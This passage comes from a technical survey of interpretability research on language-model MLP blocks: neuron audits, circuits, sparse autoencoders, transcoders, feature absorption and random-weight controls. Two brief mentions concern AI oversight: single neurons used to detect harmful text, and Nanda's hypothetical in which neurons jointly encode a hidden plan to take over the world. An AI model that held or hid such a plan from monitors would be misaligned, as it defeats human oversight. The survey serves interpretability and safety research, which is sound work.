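m(M) comes from the intact model, m(∅) from the model with every neuron fixed at its average value, and m(C) from the model with only the neurons outside the circuit fixed this way. Suppose the intact model favours "are" by 4 points, the model with all neurons fixed by 1 point, and the circuit alone by 3.7. Faithfulness is then 2.7/3 = 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same fraction but fixes the neurons inside the circuit instead of those outside it. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means the neurons outside it can't perform the task on their own.

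About 200 neurons came close to both ideals. They make up at most 0.04% of the model's 458,752 neurons, because the count includes a neuron twice if it came close at two positions in the sentence.

Earlier work had reported far larger circuits, and Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices. The first was to measure the block's output, the 4,096 numbers that W_out produces after the nonlinearity. Circuits made of the hidden units before W_out were about 100 times smaller, probably because the nonlinearity acts separately on each hidden unit but not on each output coordinate.

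The other choice is how to rank the neurons. The usual method moves a neuron's value step by step from one sentence to its partner and averages the effect on m, which takes many passes through the model and gives noisy results in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead froze the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the given sentence, which makes the rest linear. A neuron's importance is then the change in its value between the two sentences, multiplied by the slope of m with respect to that value in the frozen model. They used the frozen model only for ranking and tested the circuits on the original model. With this ranking, circuits built from neurons were as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned features.

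A circuit this small means the decision depends on few neurons, and the sentence types make it unlikely that a rule about noun position could explain all four results. The size of the circuit doesn't show what any of the 200 neurons responds to. One might respond to plural subjects, another to a few common plural nouns. The circuits also come from templates, and the neurons were ranked separately for each sentence type, so different neurons could handle "the subject is plural" in each. The model would then have four narrow predicates instead of the general one a linguist would expect. Arora and colleagues repeated the ranking without the paired partners and again got small circuits.

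### The 2026 audits

Cammarata's essay reports the largest numbers for single neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

He also returned to GPT-2 XL. In a random sample of 500 neurons, he now finds one main meaning in about 70%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the distance from 1.7%. But the surveys applied different tests:

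| Survey | Network | Unit | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | neuron | a short description predicts the values with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | neuron | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | neuron pole | one main job | about 90% |

A neuron can pass the later test and fail the earlier one, because a person may recognise a single theme in the passages that activate it strongly even when a one-line description of that theme gives poor guesses for its value at each token. The results also depend on whether an audit counts poles or neurons. If a neuron's positive pole responds to French and its negative pole to tornadoes, counting by pole gives two clean units and counting by neuron gives one mixed unit. The newsletter thezvi, which is broadly favourable to the essay, also says that the jump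 from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like.

Cammarata grants much of this. He writes that the percentage depends on how far one goes into weak activations, on depth in the network and on what one views as "one thing". He attributes many apparent second functions to the measuring tool, which used only the preceding text to judge the context. For example, the Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions, but in those cases it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

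Some of his examples are high-level. One neuron tracks the sense of righteousness that comes when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative, a condition that no list of words would pick out. He says that neurons for such feelings or social cues are among the most common he has found. Another example is harder to classify. A neuron in one of the most capable current models responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses in an encoding called Base64 and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" in both. The neuron responds to spelling, the lowest-level kind of condition, but it does so across inputs that share no visible characters, so the network must have decoded the text first.

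Neel Nanda complains that the essay's standard for "one meaning" is too loose, a criticism that applies most to the 90% figure. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting. Cammarata himself calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

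Tigges and colleagues, with Cammarata among them, published their study about four weeks after the essay, and it goes some way towards answering both critics. They replaced "does this neuron have one meaning?" with questions that have measurable answers. AI agents examined each neuron, ran experiments on it and wrote a description. Tigges and colleagues then tested the descriptions in three ways:

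- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would activate somewhere in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's value token by token where the neuron is strongly active. When these predictions stood in for the neuron, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage that removing it had caused.
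- **Writing.** From the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is weaker than it looks, because a neuron's passages are easy to tell apart from random text. If a neuron responded only to Houston, the description "cities in Texas" would still separate its passages from random text almost perfectly, since random text rarely mentions Texas. Passages about Dallas would be a harder test, because they fit the description but don't activate the neuron. The writing test guards better against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, since a description that only summarised quirks of one collection would be unlikely to help someone write new passages that activate the neuron. But it also wouldn't catch a description that is too broad, because someone writing about Texas cities will sooner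 or later mention Houston.

Simulation is the strictest of the three because it requires predicting how active the neuron is at each token, and it scores errors by how much they worsen the model's predictions. Its 73% is high for a short description, but it applies only to strong activations.

Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's strong activations into modes by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for almost all of the causal effect. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers state that some neurons are polysemantic.

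### Recursive generalization or superposition?

The mixed neurons that remain could have two explanations. Under superposition, properties share a neuron only because they seldom occur together, so which properties end up together is nearly arbitrary. Cammarata proposes instead that a neuron starts with one property and branches into neighbouring ones during training, a process he calls recursive generalization.

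His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which has the same meaning as "diy". To someone who hadn't seen how the neuron developed, its responses to a pair of letters and an English phrase would seem unrelated.

The arithmetic of training gives a reason to expect such growth. For a plain neuron with input weights v, bias b and output weights w, one training step on one token changes v by

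Δv = −η · (g · w) · f′(v · x + b) · x

where η is a small step size, x is the block's input and g is the slope of the prediction error with respect to the block's output. If writing more of w would reduce the error, g · w is negative and v moves towards x, which makes the neuron respond more strongly to such inputs. With a ReLU, f′ is zero wherever the neuron is inactive, so v can only move towards inputs that already activate it a little. The neuron therefore spreads from the weak end of its range into cases where its existing output is useful. If a neuron for "diy" already raises the scores of words like "project" or "kit", the same output helps after "do it yourself".

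However, the formula doesn't require the new case to resemble the old one in meaning. The neuron only has to activate slightly and have a useful output, and an unrelated property can meet both conditions by accident. So the formula explains why branching is likely but doesn't rule out arbitrary mixtures.

Changing the size of a network provides better evidence. If mixing came from a shortage of neurons, smaller networks should mix more. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1, the image model the classic mixed neurons come from, across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that all of them were broadly interpretable. A smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. In the last layer, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons, 99–100% became easy to interpret after changes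 to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same.

He also re-examined the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons. If the dog neurons stored "car", some later neuron would have to combine them to recover it, but he found none that does.

However, Adler and Shavit report that toy networks do learn to share neurons among unrelated conjunctions, so the architecture and training method allow it. The early-layer neurons of Gurnee and colleagues, which respond to unrelated n-grams, are also hard to explain as responses to neighbouring steps, unless someone finds what the phrases have in common. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares GPT-2 models that differ only in their random starting weights, and finds that just 1–5% of neurons have a counterpart in the other models that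 consistently activates on the same text. Arbitrary packing would give this result, since different conjunctions would share a neuron in each run. Branching could also give it if small early differences send neurons down different paths.

The main weakness of recursive generalization is that it can explain almost anything after the fact. One can usually find a chain of small steps between any two properties, especially if spelling, meaning and shared continuations all count as links. The "iy" case is persuasive because someone saw the steps in order. A fair test would be to predict a neuron's next branch from its current state, before further training, and compare the prediction with randomly chosen branches.

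A superposed neuron approximates any single predicate poorly, though a combination of neurons may approximate one well. A branched neuron is close to an "or" of related conditions. It may cover a general condition unevenly, as would a neuron that covers "do-it-yourself projects" but also activates a little on "Riyadh".

### What a neuron writes

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. Even if many unrelated inputs activate it, it can only move the stream in that vector's direction, or in the opposite direction when its activation is negative.

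In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted neurons by their contribution to the output. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

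One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that raises the score of "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron is polysemantic in the usual sense because unrelated contexts activate it, but it raises the score of the same word in both.

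The 1% figure therefore comes from a different test than the old score, and a neuron with a dozen unrelated triggers passes it if its output vector makes sense. Whether that neuron counts as a predicate depends on which condition one assigns to it. "The next word is probably 'John'" is true of both contexts, which share no particular word, so it qualifies under the definition of abstraction. But any neuron that raises one word's score has a condition of this form, and it may store nothing more general than a list of associations. The evidence for abstraction is stronger when the condition also describes what the triggers have in common, as "a state capital is wanted" does.

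In the same study, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a fact is spread across neurons that each supply a partial clue. For example, a Texas neuron and a capital neuron can together favour "Austin".

In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use single neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, based on the passages that activated them most strongly, their descriptions and their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, which suggests that they track more than particular words. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still, roughly as one would expect if the neurons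 approximate parts of the predicate "harmful" and none matches it exactly.

### Neurons in combination

Even a perfect catalogue of single neurons would leave out what they do together. Nanda gives an imaginary example, reported by Hindustan Times, in which a neuron for pointed objects contributes to a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a neuron for socks. Neither neuron's description would hint at the plan. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, Newsroom America reports, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. A description of when a neuron activates also leaves out how the neuron's inputs produce its value and how later blocks use the result.

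Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. He replies in the essay that bigger models learn narrower neurons, and that understanding one neuron constrains the explanations of those around it. The agreement experiment gives this some support, because a behaviour that needs only about 200 neurons leaves far fewer combinations to examine than one spread over all 458,752. But the experiment covers only one well-defined grammatical choice, and 200 neurons still form 19,900 pairs.

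The predicate a researcher is looking for may exist only as a weighted sum of several neurons. Auditing neurons one at a time would miss it, even if every neuron's description were correct.

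## What do learned dictionaries find in MLP blocks?

To find predicates that exist only as weighted sums of neurons, researchers train a second, simpler network on the language model's activity. This network learns a dictionary, a long list of features, only a few of which should be active on any one token.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers run text through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the values of the block's neurons at each token. Call that list of values n. A sparse autoencoder turns n into feature activations z and then tries to rebuild n from them:

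z_i = ReLU(e_i · (n − b) + c_i)

n̂ = b + Σ z_i · d_i

The vector e_i is the pattern that feature i responds to, d_i is the direction it stands for, and b and c_i are biases. Training adjusts all of them to lower

loss = ‖n − n̂‖² + λ · Σ z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, so activating a feature lowers the loss only if it removes enough error to offset the penalty. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each d_i has length 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every z_i and lengthening every d_i. Some later versions limit activity more directly. A TopK dictionary keeps only the k largest activations, and a JumpReLU dictionary sets an activation to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature.

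Suppose two neurons both have the value 3 on some kind of text. With one feature per neuron, the activations add up to 6, but one feature that points equally along both neurons can rebuild the same values exactly with an activation of 4.24. A sparse autoencoder's loss penalizes the sum of activations, so if the two neurons are often active together, the loss falls when one feature represents the pair. This is how the autoencoder can find a predicate spread over several neurons.

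### Why transcoders say more about computation

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of the block at one point, but not how the block computed it. Tracing a feature of the neurons back to the block's input means going through every neuron involved, each with its own nonlinearity, whose slope changes with the text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but we would still not know whether English surnames also activate it, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to.

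A transcoder learns to imitate the whole block. It takes the block's input x and tries to reproduce the block's output m:

z_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

m̂ = b + Σ z_i · d_i

loss = ‖m − m̂‖² + λ · Σ z_i

Each feature now has the form of a plain neuron, with one input direction, one threshold and one output direction. Dictionaries usually have very many features. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trains transcoders with 163,840 features per layer on up to billions of tokens.

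This form makes connections between layers easy to read. At a single token, feature i in an early block adds z_i · (d_i · e_j) to the sum that feature j in a later block compares with its threshold. Only z_i depends on the text. If features for "about Texas" and "a state capital is wanted" each have d_i · e_j = 1, and feature j has a bias of −1, then feature j is the Texas gate, and we can see that from the weights alone. (Contributions that pass through attention also depend on the attention weights.)

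Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to interpret a feature in the first block of GPT-2 small without looking at any text. They multiplied the feature's input direction by the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

They also rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same block's input, without knowing which was which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, which is no real difference. But 16 of the interpretable autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder features. We would expect this if the block combines token information with context, though the samples are small.

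The drawback of a transcoder is that it learns to match the block's outputs on its training text but may compute them differently from the block.

### A block of 512 neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made dictionaries popular with *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of about the simplest model that has an MLP block, a transformer with one layer and 512 ReLU neurons. They recorded the neurons' values at 8 billion tokens and trained sparse autoencoders on them with between 512 and 131,072 features, then studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely.

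One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction gives substantial weight to 27 neurons, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed it.

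One of the researchers rated features and neurons blind for interpretability. He looked at samples from eleven equal ranges between zero and the unit's maximum, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, while the median range of a feature scored 12. In an automatic test of the units' effects on the output, Claude read a description of when a unit activates and guessed which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. This is good evidence that the model uses the features, because the autoencoder is trained without information about how the neurons affect the output.

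The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the block's contribution to prediction. The remaining 21% may well contain the rarer predicates.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to get clean neurons by training models in which very few neurons are active at once. That failed, and they explain why with a toy calculation. In it, four conditions are equally common, exactly one holds at a time, and each calls for a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron detects only condition A, the model is certain when A holds and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron detects "A or B", the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. So training can favour a neuron that mixes unrelated conditions even without superposition.

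### Neurons in disguise

Three years later Shabalin and Piotrowski asked how much a transcoder adds to the neurons it replaces. In 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they compared each feature's input and output directions with those of the block's neuron poles, and found that many features were near copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if both of its directions have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, where these directions have 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such matches don't happen by chance.

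Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, their share of the dictionary rises from 5.9% in the 1B model to 37.1% in the 27B model, and their share of all activations rises from 58% to 83%. But the headline figure, that they account for over half of late-layer activations, depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model, their share of activations ranges from 14% to 59%, and it is above half for seven of the 13 transcoders. This share is usually lower in early layers.

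To test whether the other features are real, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features that appeared in both. For TopK transcoders with 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred. That is roughly the number of neuron poles the dictionary could copy (20,480), although the dictionary was about fifty times that size. Many of the features that didn't recur had barely moved from their random starting directions during training.

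The paper's abstract concludes that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the block. But its appendix reports that, for JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features, 67,000 features recurred and only 13,000 features were neuron features. At least 54,000 stable features must therefore be something else, and the paper leaves open what they are.

They also compared the transcoders' derivatives with those of the blocks. The derivative of a block is a matrix that gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. A transcoder that had found the block's real computation should match its derivative as well as its output, although it is trained only to match the output. On Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same 0.3, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. A sparse imitation can't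 reach 1, but in late layers the block's own strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders when the same number were active.

The derivative test somewhat favors neurons. The block's derivative is a sum of one term per neuron, so a feature that copies a neuron copies one of the terms. A feature that combines several neurons would match less well, even if later layers respond to that combination. The test is therefore strong evidence that the other features don't describe how the block computes, but weaker evidence that they don't describe anything the model uses.

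### What neurons miss

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether pruning an MLP block to the 50 or so strongest neurons at each token could replace using a transcoder. They measured how well the pruned block reconstructs the original output, and how far the model's predicted probabilities drift when pruned blocks replace the originals. Without correction, the pruned neurons did badly on both measures. After the researchers trained one linear map to correct the pruned output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, but the reconstruction was still worse. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to make little difference to the model's predictions. The comparison slightly favors neurons, because the linear map's training directly rewarded accurate predictions.

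Transcoders did clearly better on two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, such as "social security", the researchers picked the unit that best detected it, then checked whether the passage that activated that unit most strongly contained the phrase. For Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the phrases when the units were transcoder features and 0.0% when they were neurons. Other transcoders scored much lower. The best one for Qwen 3 4B reached 21.7%, and an ordinary TopK version reached 2.6%.

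Probes that used neurons nevertheless detected the phrases very well, with an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But a high score doesn't show that a unit responds mainly to the phrase, because a unit can help a probe tell "social security" from similar text while responding most strongly to something else. The same limitation applies to the broader comparison on 113 tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxic language, where neurons matched or beat the transcoder on all eight models.

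The phrases are also low-level predicates, since "this token is 'security' and the one before is 'social'" is a condition on particular words. So transcoders have their clearest advantage over neurons in surface predicates, not abstract ones.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how clean the units are by giving a judge model ten passages for each of two units and asking which unit another passage belonged to. The judge did about as well on neurons as on transcoder features when the passages were those that activated the units most strongly, but noticeably worse on neurons when the passages came from the whole range of activation. Transcoder features that copy neurons are active only about a third as often as those neurons, which suggests that a transcoder often keeps a neuron's strongest, cleaner activations and leaves out the rest.

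One of their cases comes closer to a predicate that no single neuron represents. When Gemma 3 4B is asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond. All three respond to "red", but one also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and another to words that sound similar, such as "ted" and "teddy". One TopK transcoder has features that activate most strongly only on "red". The output direction of one of these features is close to a weighted sum of four neurons' outputs (cosine 0.85, against 0.73 for the best single neuron). On the same prompt, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoder for this model has only copies of the three mixed neurons. Whether an investigator finds a "red" predicate here therefore depends on the choice of dictionary.

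### Weekdays

Another way to find combinations is to factorise the neurons' activity directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, put the activity in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product:

A ≈ Z · Y, with no negative numbers in Y

Each column of Z is a feature, given as weights on neurons, and the method keeps only the largest weights. Y gives how strongly each feature contributes at each token. The method needs no trained encoder, and it lists the tokens that shaped each feature. With 100 features per layer, it steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B towards a concept better than sparse autoencoder features did, and often as well as or better than directions computed from labelled examples.

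Using sentences about units of time, Shafran and colleagues found a feature for each day of the week in GPT-2. All seven features share a core of neurons, Saturday and Sunday share additional neurons with each other, and each day has a few of its own. When the researchers factorised the features again into fewer and fewer groups, single days merged into parts of the week and then into "day of the week".

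Merging is partly built into the procedure, since it has to fit the same features into fewer slots. An intervention is better evidence. The researchers gave GPT-2 Large the words "I think that", amplified one group of neurons at a time, and recorded the change in the score of each day's name:

| Amplified neurons | Monday | Tuesday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared core | +5.8 | +5.7 | +5.4 | +4.7 |
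| Monday only | +2.0 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | +0.5 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +0.7 |

The core neurons raise the scores of all seven weekday names, and the exclusive neurons then pick one out, mostly by lowering the scores of the others. The core neurons together represent the predicate "a weekday name comes next", and the more specific predicates reuse them. This is a hierarchy, but not a very abstract one, because the general predicate covers only seven words, which the model could have learned as a list.

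### Splitting and absorption

Two effects keep a dictionary from having one unit for each predicate, so we can't simply look up "names a city" and see when it is active.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides what a smaller one treats as a single feature. Bricken and colleagues' 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers decoded its strings and found ordinary text. The 16,384-feature dictionary had many more base64 features. None of these dictionaries is wrong, so no count of the block's base64 predicates is independent of dictionary size. Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting reflects how the model builds specific features out of shared neurons, and is not necessarily a by-product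 of the autoencoder.

Absorption is worse for our purposes. Suppose a block represents "starts with s" and "is the word snake" along two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. On the token "snake", both hold, and two separate features would have activations that add up to 2. But the dictionary can instead tilt the "snake" feature so that it points along both directions. That feature alone can then reconstruct the same activity with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41, and the "starts with s" feature can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty on activation is lower, so training favours this solution. The general feature now means "starts with s, but isn't snake".

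*A is for Absorption* (2024) documents this with first letters, where the right answer is easy to check. Some features that seemed to track a letter failed to activate on certain words, where a different feature carried the letter information and affected the output. None of the sparse autoencoders tested identified first letters as well as a simple probe, and tuning their settings reduced absorption without removing it. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the usual measurements. Absorption is measured by picking the features that best detect a letter and counting the words where they fail but a probe finds the letter. Splitting is measured by checking whether adding more features noticeably improves detection.

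The incentive exists whenever one condition implies another, as happens throughout a ladder of predicates. Every Dallas in Texas is a Texas city, and every Texas city is a city. A dictionary with a unit for "Dallas" can therefore reduce its total activity by leaving "names a city" off at that token. It would then understate the abstract predicates wherever it has specific ones, and a researcher who found a "city" feature that ignores Dallas, Paris and London might wrongly conclude that the model has only lists of cities. The strength of the effect depends on the method. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neither splitting nor absorption appears in their transcoders by default, though some of their changes to the training can cause them.

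### Dictionaries of random networks

If a dictionary finds predicates learned in training, it should find far fewer in an untrained network. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix in their one-layer model. Most of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. This seemed to be evidence that the features found in the trained model came from training.

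In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on deeper models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, not on MLP activity. They compared models with trained weights, weights from before training, and random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As another control, they replaced each token's vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared.

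The main measure tests how well features can be described. A language model describes a feature from passages that activate it, then uses only that description to judge which highlighted tokens activate the feature. Scores were near chance when the input was noise. Trained and random networks scored similarly, especially in the larger models. Reconstruction measures also did not clearly distinguish the two.

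A random network can do well because even random layers pass on which token is present. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = D · s with few nonzero entries in s, then multiplying by any matrix W gives W · x = (W · D) · s, a sparse sum with the same coefficients along new directions. A feature in such a network that responds to the token "Dallas" deserves a high score for the description "the word Dallas", even though training did not produce it. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that the nonlinearity may even make the activity look sparser.

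One measure used by Heap and colleagues did separate trained networks from random ones. It was the entropy of a feature's activity across different tokens, which is zero if a single token accounts for all the activity. In trained networks the entropy grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, while in random networks it was lower and did not grow. But the network that received noise also had high entropy, so high entropy is a sign of abstraction only in a feature that also has an accurate description. Heap and colleagues say only that the usual average scores can't establish that dictionaries find more in trained models than in random ones. They don't rule out that dictionaries do.

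A random network is not the only useful control, since the dictionary itself could be responsible for the good scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version the directions d_i stayed at their random starting values. In another they could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to where they began. In a third the input patterns e_i were random and fixed. Again on the residual stream, these crippled dictionaries came close to normal ones:

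| Measure | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling because editing is a causal test. If random directions allow equally good edits, a successful edit is not evidence that the dictionary found the model's own units.

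Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Each type explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, so a dictionary could miss a rare predicate that is present in the block.

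A proper null model has to rule out every way a feature can look good without the block having learned a predicate. The structure of the text can produce such features, so the control network must receive real tokens. Its weights should also match the trained weights in scale, because in Heap and colleagues' tests, random weights matched this way gave results closer to the trained network's than the true starting weights did. A flexible dictionary can also produce such features, so the comparison should include a partly random dictionary trained on the same activations. Since features for single tokens pass easily, the comparison should use features that respond across many different tokens.

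The most informative control for a claim about an MLP block would randomise only that block and leave the rest of the model trained. If a feature for "in Texas" is equally clear in the randomised block's output, the block's training did not create it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide random block can represent simple conjunctions, so the test should compare how strongly a predicate appears with and without that training, not only check whether it can be found.

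## Are these predicates abstract, or do they track surface patterns?

Controls with random weights can show that training created a unit, but not which condition the unit tracks. A unit that a researcher has labelled "in Texas" might track the state, a list of its famous cities, or the word "Texan" and a few relatives. Three tests help to tell these apart:

- Range: the unit should be active wherever the condition holds, whatever the wording, language or entity. "In Texas" should be high for Dallas, for a Spanish sentence about Houston, and for an obscure town that the text places in Texas.
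- Look-alikes: the unit should stay inactive on inputs that resemble the right ones but don't meet the condition, such as "the Oregon town of Dallas".
- Intervention: changing the unit should change the output as the predicate requires. If we replace "in Texas" with "in California", the capital should become Sacramento and the largest city Los Angeles.

Each test catches a failure that the other two can miss. A unit that responds to a fixed list of famous Texan cities fails only on the obscure town. A detector for American place names responds to a wide range of places, but it is also active on Oregon. Two units can also respond to similar text but have different effects. An article on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes two features that both seem to mean "green" but promote or suppress completely different later features. One of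 them promotes features that produce colour codes for web pages, such as #6dbe5b.

### The Texas step

To trace the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but can add to the output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. They kept the model's own attention weights, added a correction for whatever the transcoder missed, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then grouped features with related meanings by hand, into groups that included "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

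Such a graph describes the transcoder, so they tested it on the original model by pushing one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal value. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features fell, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital", "say a capital" fell and "Texas" barely changed. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model answered with something that wasn't a capital. The state and the kind of answer can therefore vary separately inside the network, which wouldn't happen if the model relied on a single stored association from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

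The swap from Texas to California, which changed the answer to "Sacramento", used features from a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues did the same with other places, they sometimes had to insert the new features more strongly before the answer changed, and in those cases the features did not stand for a US state. This suggests that the later step works best with states, so "which state is it?" describes it better than "which place is it?".

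"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports the state swaps as worked cases, without a success rate. Its method holds features before a chosen layer at fixed values, so effects on those features agree with the graph by construction, and the change in the model's answer is more informative. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the paper presents its published cases as existence proofs. It does give a rate for a different swap, tested on a random sample of 25 poems. When a feature for a planned rhyme word ("rabbit" or "green") was inserted at the end of the first line, the model ended its next line with that word in 70% of cases.

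The swap shows that the model uses a predicate for the state, which is the claim at issue here. It doesn't show that any unit stands for "the capital of California", since separate boosts to Californian names and to capitals could together produce "Sacramento". The test also lacks a prompt that looks Texan but isn't, such as one asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Oregon. If the "Texas" features stayed low on that prompt and the model answered "Salem", a list of Texan city names would be a poor explanation of those features.

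Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold for contributing to the five most likely answers. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups matching those from Claude. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who picks 23 of 257 neurons by their descriptions, with the six groups already in mind, has a good chance of finding those groups.

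The interventions are better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the values of each group of neurons by factors between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" led the model to name capitals of other states. They did not swap one state for another. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a project of about 20 hours on Gemma 2 2B, intervened on neurons by comparing prompts and concludes that this can partly substitute for a learned dictionary, but the project is too small to settle much.

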